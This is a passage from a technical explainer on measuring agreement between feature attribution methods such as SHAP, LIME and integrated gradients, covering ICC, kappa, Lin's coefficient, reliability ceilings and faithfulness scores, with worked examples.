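Unrelated rankings therefore have an expected W of $1/m$, or 0.5 for two methods. Converting W to $\bar\rho$ gives a chance level of zero and allows comparisons between studies with different numbers of methods.

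The formula for W assumes complete rankings without ties, although a correction for ties exists. It also gives every position the same weight. In a text of 300 words, most words may have scores close to zero. Their order is then largely noise, but it counts as much as the order of the top ten. Kappa for the top $k$ avoids this problem by ignoring order.

### Correlation compared with agreement

If one method scores five features 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and another scores them 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, the Pearson correlation is 1 even though the methods give different scores for every feature. Multiplying all of one method's scores by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change the correlation.

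Lin's concordance coefficient, which the statistician Lawrence Lin proposed in 1989, is lower when scores differ in level or spread:

$$\rho_c = \frac{2s_{xy}}{s_x^2 + s_y^2 + (\bar{x}-\bar{y})^2}$$

Here $s_{xy}$ is the covariance. If the variances and covariance are calculated by dividing by the number of features, the example gives 2 × 4/(2 + 8 + 9) = 0.42.

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, extends this idea to several methods. It is the share of the total variance that comes from real differences between the items. The version for absolute agreement between single measurements is ICC(2,1). *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), which compares AI systems as exam graders, gives it as

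$$\text{ICC}(2,1) = \frac{MS_R - MS_E}{MS_R + (m-1)MS_E + \frac{m}{n}(MS_C - MS_E)}$$

for $n$ items and $m$ methods. The three mean squares measure variation between items ($MS_R$), variation between methods ($MS_C$) and what is left over ($MS_E$). Another version, ICC(3,1), leaves out the last term of the denominator, so a constant offset between methods doesn't lower it. It measures consistency rather than absolute agreement. Both versions assume that the methods have about the same error variance.

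| Statistic | Value for 1 to 5 against their doubles |
|---|---|
| Pearson, Spearman and Kendall's W | 1.00 |
| ICC(3,1), consistency | 0.80 |
| ICC(2,1), absolute agreement | 0.48 |
| Lin's coefficient | 0.42 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, interval scale | 0.32 |

The raters in *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026) showed the same gap, ordering the consultations more consistently than they scored them. Correlations between pairs of raters ranged from about 0.57 to 0.92, but the ICC(2,1) for the overall score was 0.57.

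An ICC can also look high because it describes the average of several raters' scores. In *The Proxy Presumption*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) treated eight variants of one text measure as eight raters and scored 2,000 texts with each. The ICC was 0.85 for a single variant and 0.98 for the average of all eight. Analysts could treat eight settings of LIME as raters in the same way, but someone who will run only one setting needs the ICC for a single setting.

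*An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data* (2026) reports an alpha of 0.44, a W of 0.50 and an ICC of 0.89 for the same expert ratings. It attributes the gap between alpha and the ICC to some reviewers being stricter than others, which lowers alpha but not a consistency ICC. That is probably part of the reason, but this ICC also describes the panel's average rating, which would be more reliable than a single reviewer's rating even if all the reviewers were equally strict.

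### When attribution scores share a unit

Statistics of absolute agreement only make sense for scores in the same unit. Integrated gradients, Shapley values, basic LRP and gradient times input share a unit if they explain the same output on the same scale, but not if, for example, one explains a probability and another explains a logit. The plain gradient doesn't share a unit with any of them.

Some analysts divide each score in an explanation by the sum of the explanation's absolute scores. This makes explanations comparable by turning scores into shares, but it hides differences in size. For example, scores of 4 and 2 become identical to scores of 0.4 and 0.2. Correlations or rankings are safer when the units differ, as long as the analyst doesn't call the result absolute agreement.

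For scores in a common unit, Bland and Altman's limits of agreement are often more useful than a coefficient. The analyst subtracts one method's score from the other's in each case, then finds the mean $\bar{d}$ and standard deviation $s$ of the differences:

$$\bar{d} \pm 1.96\,s$$

If the differences between two methods' measurements are roughly normally distributed, about 95% of them fall between the limits of agreement. In 1986, Bland and Altman compared two meters that measure how fast a person can breathe out. The readings of 17 people correlated at 0.94, but the limits ran from about −80 to +76 litres per minute. That range was too wide for clinical use, which a coefficient between 0 and 1 could not have shown.

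The limits can also show that a disagreement is easy to correct. In the risk model with 0.1 point per year of age, a baseline of zero always gives age 6 points more than a baseline of 60 does. For patients aged 50, 60 and 70, Lin's coefficient is only 0.04, but both limits are 6, so subtracting 6 from the zero-baseline scores would remove the difference.

When two attribution methods satisfy completeness and use the same baseline, the differences between their scores for one prediction sum to zero. The average difference over all features is therefore zero even if one method consistently scores age higher and the other consistently scores income higher. Calculating the limits of agreement separately for each feature, across many predictions, avoids this problem. Bland and Altman's method also assumes that the differences don't grow with the scores. When they do, as in the example with doubled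 scores, Bland and Altman recommend taking logarithms first. This doesn't work for attribution scores, which can be negative, so calculating separate limits for small and large scores may be the simplest option.

### Low variation and lopsided categories

The ICC depends on how much the items vary as well as on the methods. If the measurement errors have a standard deviation of 1 point and the items' true values have a standard deviation of 3 points, the ICC is 9/(9 + 1) = 0.90. If the true values have a standard deviation of only 0.5 points, the same errors give an ICC of 0.25/(0.25 + 1) = 0.20.

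Different measures of agreement can give conflicting results for the same ratings. *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes software that answers questions about what the parts of a neural network do. Nine people rated its answers on seven qualities, such as correctness and coherence, using five-point scales. For answers about an image-generating network, two raters were within one point of each other 78% of the time, but ICC(2,1) averaged 0.07, alpha 0.02 and Fleiss' kappa −0.02.

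Chouman and colleagues call the 78% strong practical agreement. They say the disagreement wasn't random and attribute the low coefficients to expertise, because experts gave lower ratings than beginners. Their numbers give these claims little support. Raters gave exactly the same score 32% of the time, and a kappa of −0.02 implies that chance alone would produce about 34%. Being within one point is also easy when most ratings are near 4. If raters picked at random, choosing 5 in 35% of cases, 4 in 38%, 3 in 20%, 2 in 5% and 1 in 2%, the average would be 4.0, as in the study, and two raters would be within one point 75% of the time.

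The gap between beginners and experts is too small to explain much of the disagreement between raters. Beginners averaged 4.17 and experts 3.76, a difference of 0.41, which adds 0.41², or 0.17, to the average squared difference between a beginner's rating and an expert's. The agreement rates imply an average squared difference of at least 1.3 across all pairs of raters. Chouman and colleagues also cite Kendall's W as evidence that raters agreed on which qualities were better. W was 0.26 for this network and 0.08 for an image classifier, but it would average 0.11 for nine unrelated rankings.

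Low variation probably contributed. The average scores for the seven qualities ranged only from 3.82 to 4.16, and if the answers were about equally good, raters had few real differences to agree on. The ICC can't distinguish similar answers from careless rating. Adding deliberately bad answers would help show whether the raters could tell good from bad, but it would also raise the ICC. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* left two very easy answer sheets out of its statistics for that reason. An ICC needs a description of the cases behind it because it only applies to cases with a similar spread.

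Lopsided categories also lower kappa. *Measurement in Health and Disease* gives the example of two doctors judging whether operations were appropriate. If each doctor picks "appropriate" at random half the time, they will agree on 50% of cases, but if each picks it 80% of the time, they will agree on 68%. Higher chance agreement leaves less room for improvement over chance, so each disagreement lowers kappa more.

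Two deception probes that each correctly classify 95% of honest conversations and 95% of deceptive ones, with independent errors, would agree on 90.5% of conversations regardless of how many are deceptive. If half of the conversations are deceptive, kappa is 0.81. If 2% are, kappa is 0.25, because most flags are false alarms and the two probes mostly raise them on different conversations. The low kappa correctly reflects how poorly the flags match, but it doesn't mean the probes have become worse. Publishing the four counts (both flag, neither flags, only A flags, only B flags) lets readers tell these cases apart.

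### The reliability ceiling

Random error also limits how strongly two methods can correlate. A method's reliability is the fraction of the variance in its scores that isn't random error, and the correlation between two independent runs estimates it. Random error increases the variance of each method's scores. If the errors of the two methods are independent, it adds nothing to the covariance between them, so

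$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_A R_B} \;\le\; \sqrt{R_A R_B}$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the reliabilities and $r_{\text{true}}$ is the correlation the methods would have without random error. Li and colleagues trace this bound to the psychologist Charles Spearman, who published it in 1904.

If reruns of LIME correlate at 0.60 and reruns of KernelSHAP at 0.90, the highest correlation to expect between the two methods is √(0.60 × 0.90), or about 0.73. An observed correlation of 0.55 would then be about 0.75 (0.55/0.73) without the noise. Zhicheng Lin's 2027 review of psychological research on language models, *From Prompts to Constructs*, gives an example in which only one measure is noisy. A measure with a reliability of 0.40 can't correlate above 0.63 with even a perfectly reliable criterion.

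*How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) uses the ICC of averaged human ratings as the highest correlation an ideal model could reach with them. Under the paper's own assumptions, the limit is the square root of that ICC, so the published ceiling is too low. For example, if the ICC is 0.81, an ideal model can reach a correlation of 0.90.

An analyst can use the ceiling to judge whether more computing would help. The plain gradient has a reliability of 1 for a fixed model. Krishna and colleagues used enough samples to bring the other methods close to that, so the ceilings in their comparison were probably near 1.

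Two methods' errors may be correlated. If SHAP and LIME use the same random set of altered inputs, an unrepresentative set can skew both methods' scores in the same direction, and their correlation may exceed the ceiling. Drawing a separate set for each method prevents this. Small samples can also produce a corrected correlation above 1, which is impossible for the true value, so it is best to publish the uncorrected correlation as well.

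### Intervals

All of these statistics are estimates from a limited number of cases. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) criticises brain-imaging researchers for drawing conclusions from an ICC without reporting its uncertainty, and the same criticism applies to a kappa or a W.

The bootstrap gives a confidence interval for any of these statistics. The analyst draws predictions at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original sample, recalculates the statistic, and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. Each draw should take a whole prediction, with all its features and all the methods' scores, because the features within one prediction are not independent. If one feature is in the top five, there is one fewer place for the others. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* resamples whole exam questions for the same reason.

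For a simple average, a short calculation is enough to find the confidence interval. Suppose the average overlap on COMPAS is 0.80 across 100 defendants, with a standard deviation of 0.12. The standard error is then 0.012, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.78 to 0.82. Correcting the average and both ends of the interval for chance gives a kappa of 0.30, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.38. The corrected interval is 3.5 times as wide because the correction divides by 1 − 5/7, where 5/7 is the overlap expected by chance.

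Most of the statistics also have their own formulas, which need $N$ independent cases.

| Statistic | 95% interval without resampling | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | $\kappa \pm 1.96\sqrt{p_o(1-p_o)/[N(1-p_e)^2]}$ | Approximate, and often too wide |
| Krippendorff's alpha | No simple formula; software uses the bootstrap | Resample items with all their values |
| Kendall's W | Average W over predictions, ± 1.96 standard errors | The usual chi-squared test only tests for no agreement |
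| Pearson correlation | Convert $r$ to $\operatorname{artanh}(r)$, add and subtract $1.96/\sqrt{N-3}$, convert back | Assumes roughly normal scores |
| Lin's coefficient | Same conversion, with Lin's own standard error | Sensitive to outliers |
| ICC | From the F distribution | Assumes normal errors |
| Limits of agreement | Each limit ± $1.96\sqrt{3s^2/N}$ | Wide in small samples |

Researchers and software packages commonly calculate the variance of Fleiss' kappa with a formula that is not valid for confidence intervals, according to *Large-Sample Variance of Fleiss Generalized Kappa*, which proposes a replacement.

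An interval only covers the kind of variation that the analyst sampled. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) resamples items 2,000 times but notes that its intervals apply to the three annotators it used. Similarly, an interval from resampled predictions doesn't cover methods outside the comparison or other models. In the breast cancer example, SHAP's ranking of two measurements flipped between retrained models about half the time. Thousands of extra predictions from one model would have narrowed the interval without revealing those flips. To cover that variation, the analyst has to retrain the model several times and resample the models too.

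## Is the disagreement error, or are the methods measuring different things?

Take the model $f = 10x_1 + x_2$ at the input (0.1, 5), where the output is 6. It has no hidden layers and nothing to estimate, so anyone can check an attribution method's scores by hand. For SHAP, each score is the coefficient times the gap between the feature's value and its baseline. (*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives this formula with the feature's average as the baseline.)

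| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | A check on the score for $x_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 10 | 1 | Raising $x_1$ by 0.01 raises the output by 0.1 |
| Gradient times input | 1 | 5 | Setting $x_1$ to 0 lowers the output by 1 |
| SHAP, baseline (0, 0) | 1 | 5 | Setting $x_1$ to 0 lowers the output by 1 |
| SHAP, baseline (1, 4) | −9 | 1 | Setting $x_1$ to 1 raises the output by 9 |

The gradient ranks $x_1$ first, while gradient times input ranks $x_2$ first. Moving the SHAP baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 4) returns $x_1$ to first place by absolute value, but its score is negative. All the checks pass, so none of the scores is wrong.

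The table contains three measurands: the sensitivity of the output, the contribution relative to (0, 0), and the contribution relative to (1, 4). A difference between two methods is evidence of error only if both are supposed to measure the same measurand.

Which measurand is useful depends on the question. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) uses a model that predicts capital in ten years from two investments, $C = 1.05x_1 + 10x_2$. An investor deciding where to put one more euro should look at the gradient, which favours the second investment. An investor who has already put 100,000 euros into the first and 1,000 into the second, and wants to know where most of the final capital will come from, should look at each investment's contribution. The contributions are 105,000 and 10,000 euros, so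 most of the capital will come from the first investment.

### The choices that define an attribution

Sarpong and Commey sort attribution methods by five choices. The value function determines the model's output when some features are absent. The reference is the baseline, which can be one input or a whole dataset. The path runs from the baseline to the input, and a method adds up gradients along it. The perturbation distribution determines which altered inputs a method such as LIME uses. The conservation rule determines how LRP and DeepLIFT divide a score among the units of the layer below.

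The value function is easy to overlook because methods with different value functions can share a name. Suppose a model's output is $x_1$, and a second feature, $x_2$, always equals $x_1$ in the data but is ignored by the model. Both features average 0, and both are 4 in the case being explained. The version of SHAP that fills in absent features from other records measures which features the model uses, and it gives scores of 4 and 0. The version that fills them in only with values plausible given the features present measures which features carry information about the prediction. Knowing that $x_2$ is 4 reveals that $x_1$ is 4, so this version gives scores of 2 and 2.

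*The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) points out that several versions of the Shapley value are used to explain models, even though Shapley's formula is the only one that satisfies his conditions. Some versions retrain the model for every set of features. A report that gives "the SHAP value" without stating the value function and baseline therefore does not specify its measurand.

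When two methods disagree, Sarpong and Commey recommend checking that both explain the same output and use the same features, for example whole words rather than parts of words. The analyst then compares the value functions and baselines, and estimates each method's approximation error by rerunning the method with many more samples or steps. The analyst should report a substantive disagreement only if all of this matches.

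The protocol should also compare paths and perturbation distributions, which Sarpong and Commey include in the principle behind it. Otherwise it would not show why integrated gradients and Shapley values divide $\min(x_1, x_2)$ differently, even with the same baseline and no approximation error.

Their principle that disagreement under different choices "reflects the choices, not the model" is too strong. For $f = 1 - e^{-5x}$ at $x = 1$, an example from the same survey, gradient times input gives 0.034 and integrated gradients with a baseline of zero give 0.993. The two would match if the model were linear. They differ because the output has levelled off by $x = 1$, which is a fact about the model.

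Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, prove a more general result of this kind. An analyst can score a feature by adding it to an empty input, by removing it from the complete input, or by calculating its Shapley value. If the three scores use the same value function, any differences between them are weighted sums of the interactions that involve the feature. Their example model contains the term $3x_1x_2$, where $x_1$ averages 0 and $x_2$ is equally often 1 and −1. At $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 1$, the three scores for $x_1$ are 0, 6 and 3. Among inputs with $x_2 = 1$, the term is $3x_1$, and all three scores are 6. *GRANITE* uses this result to reduce disagreement by dividing the data into regions where features interact less.

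They also show that the two versions of SHAP in the duplicate-feature example differ only because features depend on one another. Neither theorem covers a change of baseline, which alone reversed a sign in $f = 10x_1 + x_2$, a model with no interactions.

### Koenen and Wright's four groups

Koenen and Wright attribute most disagreement to baselines and group methods by how they measure an effect. To illustrate, they trained a network on data generated by $Y = X_1 + X_2 + X_3^2 + X_4$ plus noise. $X_2$ averages 2, and raising it by 1 raises the outcome by 1.

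| Group | Examples | Scores for $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Gradient, SmoothGrad | About 1 in every case |
| Fixed reference | Gradient times input, basic LRP | About 2 on average |
| Chosen reference | Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT | About 2 on average with a baseline of zero, about 0 with an average baseline |
| Shapley-based | DeepSHAP, expected gradients | About 0 on average |

DeepSHAP and expected gradients average the results of DeepLIFT or integrated gradients over many baselines from the data. Their scores centre on zero because they compare each case with the typical case.

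A method that fails at one task can succeed at another. Koenen and Wright ran another simulation in which only 10 of 20 features affected the outcome, and checked whether those 10 had the largest scores. The gradient had measured contributions poorly, but for linear effects it separated the relevant features from the irrelevant ones almost perfectly. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT with an average baseline did noticeably worse. With such a baseline, a feature close to its average value scores close to zero, even if the model relies on it strongly.

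Because the simulations left out interactions, Koenen and Wright's conclusion about baselines is safest for models in which the features have mostly separate effects.

### Different names for the same calculation

Some methods agree because they are algebraically identical. Ancona and colleagues show that a common form of LRP equals gradient times input if all of the network's nonlinear units are ReLUs. Let unit $j$ receive $z_j = \sum_i x_i w_{ij} + b_j$, where $b_j$ is its bias term, and let its output be $a_j$. Suppose the unit's relevance equals its output times the gradient, $R_j = a_j\,\partial f/\partial a_j$. This is true at the top of the network, where the relevance is the output itself. LRP then passes down

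$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j} R_j = x_i \sum_j w_{ij}\,\frac{a_j}{z_j}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j}$$

Gradient times input has the same form but uses the unit's slope, $da_j/dz_j$, instead of the ratio $a_j/z_j$. For a ReLU, both are 1 when the unit is active and 0 when it isn't, so the two methods match at this layer and, by the same argument, at each layer below. For a tanh unit, the ratio at $z = 2$ is 0.48 but the slope is 0.07, so the methods diverge. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) derives the same equivalence for ReLU networks in a different way.

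Sarpong and Commey add the condition that the network has no bias terms. Only some versions of LRP need this condition. Ancona and colleagues include the bias in the denominator $z_j$, so their result holds for networks with biases. Software that leaves the bias out gives different scores. For example, the single unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(x + 1)$ outputs 2 at $x = 1$. Gradient times input and LRP with the bias in the denominator both give $x$ a score of 1, while LRP without it gives $x$ a score of 2.

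| Methods | When they give the same scores |
|---|---|
| LRP and gradient times input | Only ReLU units, bias in the denominator, negligible stabiliser |
| LRP and DeepLIFT (standard "Rescale" rule, baseline of zero) | No biases, and units that turn 0 into 0 |
| Integrated gradients (baseline of zero) and gradient times input | A linear model, or a ReLU network without biases |
| KernelSHAP and exact Shapley values | Same value function, and every set of features included |
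| SmoothGrad and the gradient | In the limit as the added noise shrinks to zero |

In a ReLU network without biases, shrinking the input towards zero leaves the same units active, so the gradient is constant along the path that integrated gradients uses. With a baseline of zero, gradient times input, LRP, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients then give identical scores, so matching heatmaps from these four methods count as only one result.

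### Attribution as approximation

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, describe eight attribution methods as ways to approximate a model $f$ with a linear function $g$ around an input $x_0$:

$$g^* = \arg\min_g\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim Z}\,\big[\ell(f, g, x_0, \xi)\big]$$

Here $\xi$ is a random change to the input, $Z$ determines which changes are likely, and $\ell$ measures how badly $g$ matches $f$ on the changed input. The neighbourhood is the range of changed inputs.

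For SmoothGrad, the changes are random noise and $\ell$ is the squared difference between the slopes of $f$ and $g$. The slope that minimizes the average squared difference from a set of slopes is their mean, which is what SmoothGrad calculates. Integrated gradients also matches slopes, but on scaled-down copies of the input. LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion (which removes one feature at a time) switch features on and off and match outputs instead of slopes.

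Han and colleagues prove that no explanation is accurate in every neighbourhood. However well $g$ fits one neighbourhood, its error in some other neighbourhood is at least as large as the worst-case error of the best possible linear function. The network $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ is an example. A flat line at 1 is exact for $x$ between 1 and 2 but off by 1 at $x = 0$, while a line that is exact at 0 and 2 is off by ½ at $x = 1$.

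The theorem assumes that no function of the permitted kind fits the model everywhere. If the model is linear, one explanation can be exact in all neighbourhoods. The theorem also doesn't show that the neighbourhood with the large error matters to anyone, or that methods with the same neighbourhood and loss will disagree. Grad-CAM doesn't fit the framework, so the theorem can't explain its disagreements with LIME and SHAP on medical images.

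Han and colleagues also propose choosing a method by whether its explanation recovers the weights of a linear model. They tested this on a linear regression that predicted life expectancy from 20 features. The gradient and SmoothGrad recovered the weights. Integrated gradients, gradient times input, LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion instead returned each weight multiplied by its input.

Koenen and Wright apply the opposite standard. For a linear model, they want scores proportional to the weight times the input, so the gradient fails their test. Each test is reasonable for its own measurand. Han and colleagues' recommendation of gradient-like methods for continuous data is suitable for measuring sensitivity but not contributions.

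### What the impossibility theorem proves

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines what we can learn from attribution scores about a model's behaviour near an input. For example, a loan applicant may want to know whether a slightly higher income would raise their chances. The theorem covers every method that satisfies completeness and linearity, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of functions, one for each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function.

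Two models with one feature each illustrate the problem. The baseline is 0 and the input is 1. Model A is $f = x$. Model B rises from 0 at the baseline to 1.5 at $x = 0.5$, then falls with a slope of −1, passing through 1 at $x = 1$. Both outputs go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, so any method that satisfies completeness gives the feature a score of 1 in both models. But the gradient at the input is 1 for A and −1 for B, because a small increase in $x$ raises the output of A and lowers the output of B.

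The theorem extends this to any two patterns of behaviour near the input. If a user relies only on the scores to distinguish them, the worst-case detection rate can be no higher than the worst-case false-alarm rate, which is no better than random guessing. The result requires a continuous feature, a baseline that extends outside the neighbourhood, and a class of models flexible enough to combine either pattern near the input with piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Reasonably large neural networks are flexible enough, but linear models aren't.

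Other papers have overstated the result. *The Attribution Impossibility* describes it as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. Sarpong and Commey take it to mean that disagreement among methods is unavoidable, but the theorem is about one method at a time. It shows that the correct value of one measurand may give no information about another. It doesn't show that the scores are wrong, since 1 is the correct contribution relative to the baseline for both A and B.

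The theorem also concerns the worst model in the class, which training might rarely produce. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They tested whether the scores showed which way to change a feature to raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but all the methods were near chance on images. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) also concludes that common explanations are uninformative without assumptions about the model, but informative if the model is known to be simple or robust.

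Someone who wants to know how a model behaves near an input can test it directly by running it on altered inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues consider ten pixels where a watermark appears, and a model whose output can change only at a limited rate. If the model's sensitivity to those pixels is of the size they specify, about 20,000 runs give a better than 90% chance of detecting it, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so this approach works best for narrow questions.

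### Telling the three causes apart

Two methods may disagree because they measure different things, because one uses too few samples, or because the software is faulty. To find out which, an analyst needs to use the same saved model for every run. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) found across 24 datasets that models with identical predictions can have substantially different attributions, especially if the models are of different types. Retraining between runs would therefore add another possible cause of disagreement.

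It is best to check the software first. The analyst can run each method on small models for which the method's definition gives an exact answer, such as $10x_1 + x_2$, $x_1x_2$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)$. A wrong answer means the software has a fault or uses a setting the analyst didn't know about, such as a default baseline.

The analyst should then check the software on the real model. The gradient should match the effect of a tiny change to each feature. Integrated gradients should add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. Checking this sum can reveal a wrong baseline or too few steps, but not two swapped columns. With twenty features and a single baseline, exact Shapley values can be calculated in about a million runs of the model. If an exact answer is impractical, the analyst can compare the scores with those from a second implementation. Han and colleagues compared their own versions of seven methods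 with those in Captum, Meta's attribution library, and found very similar scores.

Sampling noise can also make two methods disagree. Suppose KernelSHAP gives age a score of 3.0 and integrated gradients gives it 2.2. If KernelSHAP's score has a standard deviation of 0.5 across reruns and the integrated gradients score doesn't vary, the gap of 0.8 is only 1.6 standard deviations and could easily be noise. With sixteen times as many samples, the standard deviation falls to about 0.125. If the gap is still 0.8, it is more than six standard deviations, and noise is not a plausible explanation.

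Finally, the analyst matches the methods' settings one at a time: the output, the features, the value function, the baseline, and the path or perturbation distribution. If the gap closes when both methods use the same baseline, the baseline was the cause. Some methods, such as the gradient and KernelSHAP, can't be given the same settings. If each correctly computes the quantity it is defined to measure, the remaining gap is a difference between measurands.

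| Check | Different measurands | Sampling noise | Faulty software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun with new seeds | Gap stays | Gap varies | Gap usually stays |
| Use sixteen times as many samples | Gap stays | Gap shrinks to about a quarter | Gap usually stays |
| Compare each method with its definition | Both match | Match on average | At least one doesn't match |
| Make the settings match | Gap closes if all settings can match | Gap still varies | Gap usually stays |

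The order matters because several causes can be present at once. For example, noise can hide the effect of a new baseline, and faulty software may ignore the new baseline.

The published results of the COMPAS comparison by Krishna and colleagues allow only part of this test. Noise is already unlikely, so the best explanation is that the methods measure different things, but ruling out software faults would require running the same code on models with known answers.

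## Can a faithfulness score decide which method is right?

When two attribution methods disagree, researchers often delete the features that each method ranks highest and measure how far the model's output falls. The method whose top features cause the larger fall gets the better faithfulness score. Deleting a pixel means replacing it, for example with grey or a random colour.

### Two scores, step by step

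Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, examined two common scores. The area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC, deletes pixels one after another and averages the drop in output. For one image it is

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\big[f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)})\big]$$

where $x^{(0)}$ is the original image, $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ deletions, and $L$ is the number of deletions. Suppose a network gives a picture a 0.90 probability of showing a frog, and a method gives pixels A, B and C relevance scores of 5, 3 and 1. Deleting A lowers the probability to 0.60, deleting B as well lowers it to 0.40, and deleting C lowers it to 0.30. The drops from 0.90 are 0.30, 0.50 and 0.60, so AOPC is 1.40/4 = 0.35. Researchers can also delete the least relevant pixels first, in which case a good method should have a low AOPC.

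The second score, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed in 2018, is the Pearson correlation between each pixel's relevance and the drop caused by deleting that pixel while leaving the others in place. If deleting only A, only B or only C causes drops of 0.30, 0.10 and 0.20 respectively, the correlation with their relevances of 5, 3 and 1 is 0.5. C affects the two scores differently because deleting it alone causes a larger drop than deleting it after A and B. The correlation score is still in use, for example in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026).

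### Images as raters

Tomsett and colleagues didn't know each pixel's true relevance, so they couldn't test whether the scores are valid. Instead they tested whether the scores are reliable. They used an analogy from psychology in which the attribution methods are tests, the network is the person taking them, and each image is a rater that ranks the methods by their faithfulness scores. If a score is reliable, different images should produce similar rankings.

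They trained one network on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes, and it classified 86% of the test images correctly. On all 10,000 test images, they compared four methods: sensitivity (the size of the gradient), gradient times input, DeepSHAP, and deep Taylor decomposition, a relative of LRP that gives only positive relevance. They also included edge detection, which highlights outlines without using the network. They replaced up to 100 of each image's 1,024 pixels with either the dataset's average colour or random colours.

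The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, the agreement between images beyond chance, with AOPC measured over 100 deletions.

| Score | Average colour, with edge detection | Average colour, without | Random colours, with edge detection | Random colours, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOPC, most relevant first | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| AOPC, least relevant first | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Correlation score | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

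The highest alpha, 0.48, is well below 0.65, a common minimum for reliable ratings. It is that high partly because edge detection consistently ranked low on this score. Without edge detection, the highest alpha is 0.37.

Tomsett and colleagues did not test repeatability because they reasoned that the attribution methods give the same result every time. But the random colours differ from run to run, so the faithfulness score can still change. This may explain part of the fall from 0.48 to 0.22, and averaging several random draws per image would show how much.

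A low alpha is a bigger problem for single images than for averages. If alpha is the reliability of one image's ranking, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average over $N$ images:

$$R_N = \frac{N\alpha}{1 + (N-1)\alpha}$$

Ten images are enough for a reliability of 0.90 when alpha is 0.48, and a hundred images give 0.81 when alpha is 0.04. The average ranking over 10,000 images is therefore stable, but it is little help in predicting which method is best for the next image.

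### Opposite rankings from the same pixels

Even when average faithfulness scores were stable, they conflicted over which method was best. When Tomsett and colleagues deleted the most relevant pixels first, replacing them with the average colour gave gradient times input the best average score, and replacing them with random colours gave SHAP the best. When they deleted the least relevant pixels first, the ranking reversed. Edge detection, which ignores the network, and deep Taylor decomposition did best, SHAP came third and gradient times input came last.

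They offer two explanations. The first is that edge detection and deep Taylor decomposition give low relevance to large blocks of plain colour, and replacing those blocks with the average colour removes little information. The second is that gradient times input and SHAP treat the pixels with the most negative scores as the "least relevant". These pixels supposedly count against the predicted class, so deleting them should raise the output. But the network was already more than 99% confident on 59% of the images, which left the output almost no room to rise. On the 1,600 images where its confidence was 80% or less, both methods did better than random deletion.

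More generally, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that two standard scores can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Comprehensiveness is the drop in output after deleting the selected features, and a large drop is good. Sufficiency is the drop after deleting all the other features, and a small drop is good.

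Suppose a model rates how negative a review is. It adds 0.6 if the review contains "terrible" or "awful" or both, and 0.3 if it contains "late". A review with all three words scores 0.9.

| Selected word | Drop after deleting it | Drop after keeping only it |
|---|---|---|
| "terrible" | 0 | 0.3 |
| "late" | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Comprehensiveness favours "late", because "awful" can stand in for "terrible". Sufficiency favours "terrible", because that word alone produces most of the model's score. Both results are correct, but they measure different things. Deleting the most relevant pixels first is similar to a test of comprehensiveness, and deleting the least relevant first is similar to a test of sufficiency, so the two need not agree.

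Tomsett and colleagues studied only one model and one task, so they present their results as an illustration that faithfulness scores can be unreliable. They recommend that others run the same checks on their own models and data.

### Attempts to make the scores more reliable

*Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) extended the checks to 14 attribution methods and eight datasets, with 256 correctly classified images from each dataset. Alpha was mostly low, no score was reliable on every dataset, and most scores correlated only weakly with one another. The ranking of the methods also depended on the dataset. DeepSHAP beat DeepLIFT, which takes less computation, on 60% to 80% of ImageNet photographs by most scores, but lost to it on most images of handwritten digits.

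Changing the replacement value mattered less than in the 2019 experiment. On ImageNet, versions of the same deletion or insertion score with different replacement values had correlations of 0.54 to 0.89. (Insertion starts from a blank image and adds pixels back.) However, each correlation was calculated across images for a single attribution method, so it would not be affected by a change that raised SHAP's score equally on every image and moved it ahead of another method.

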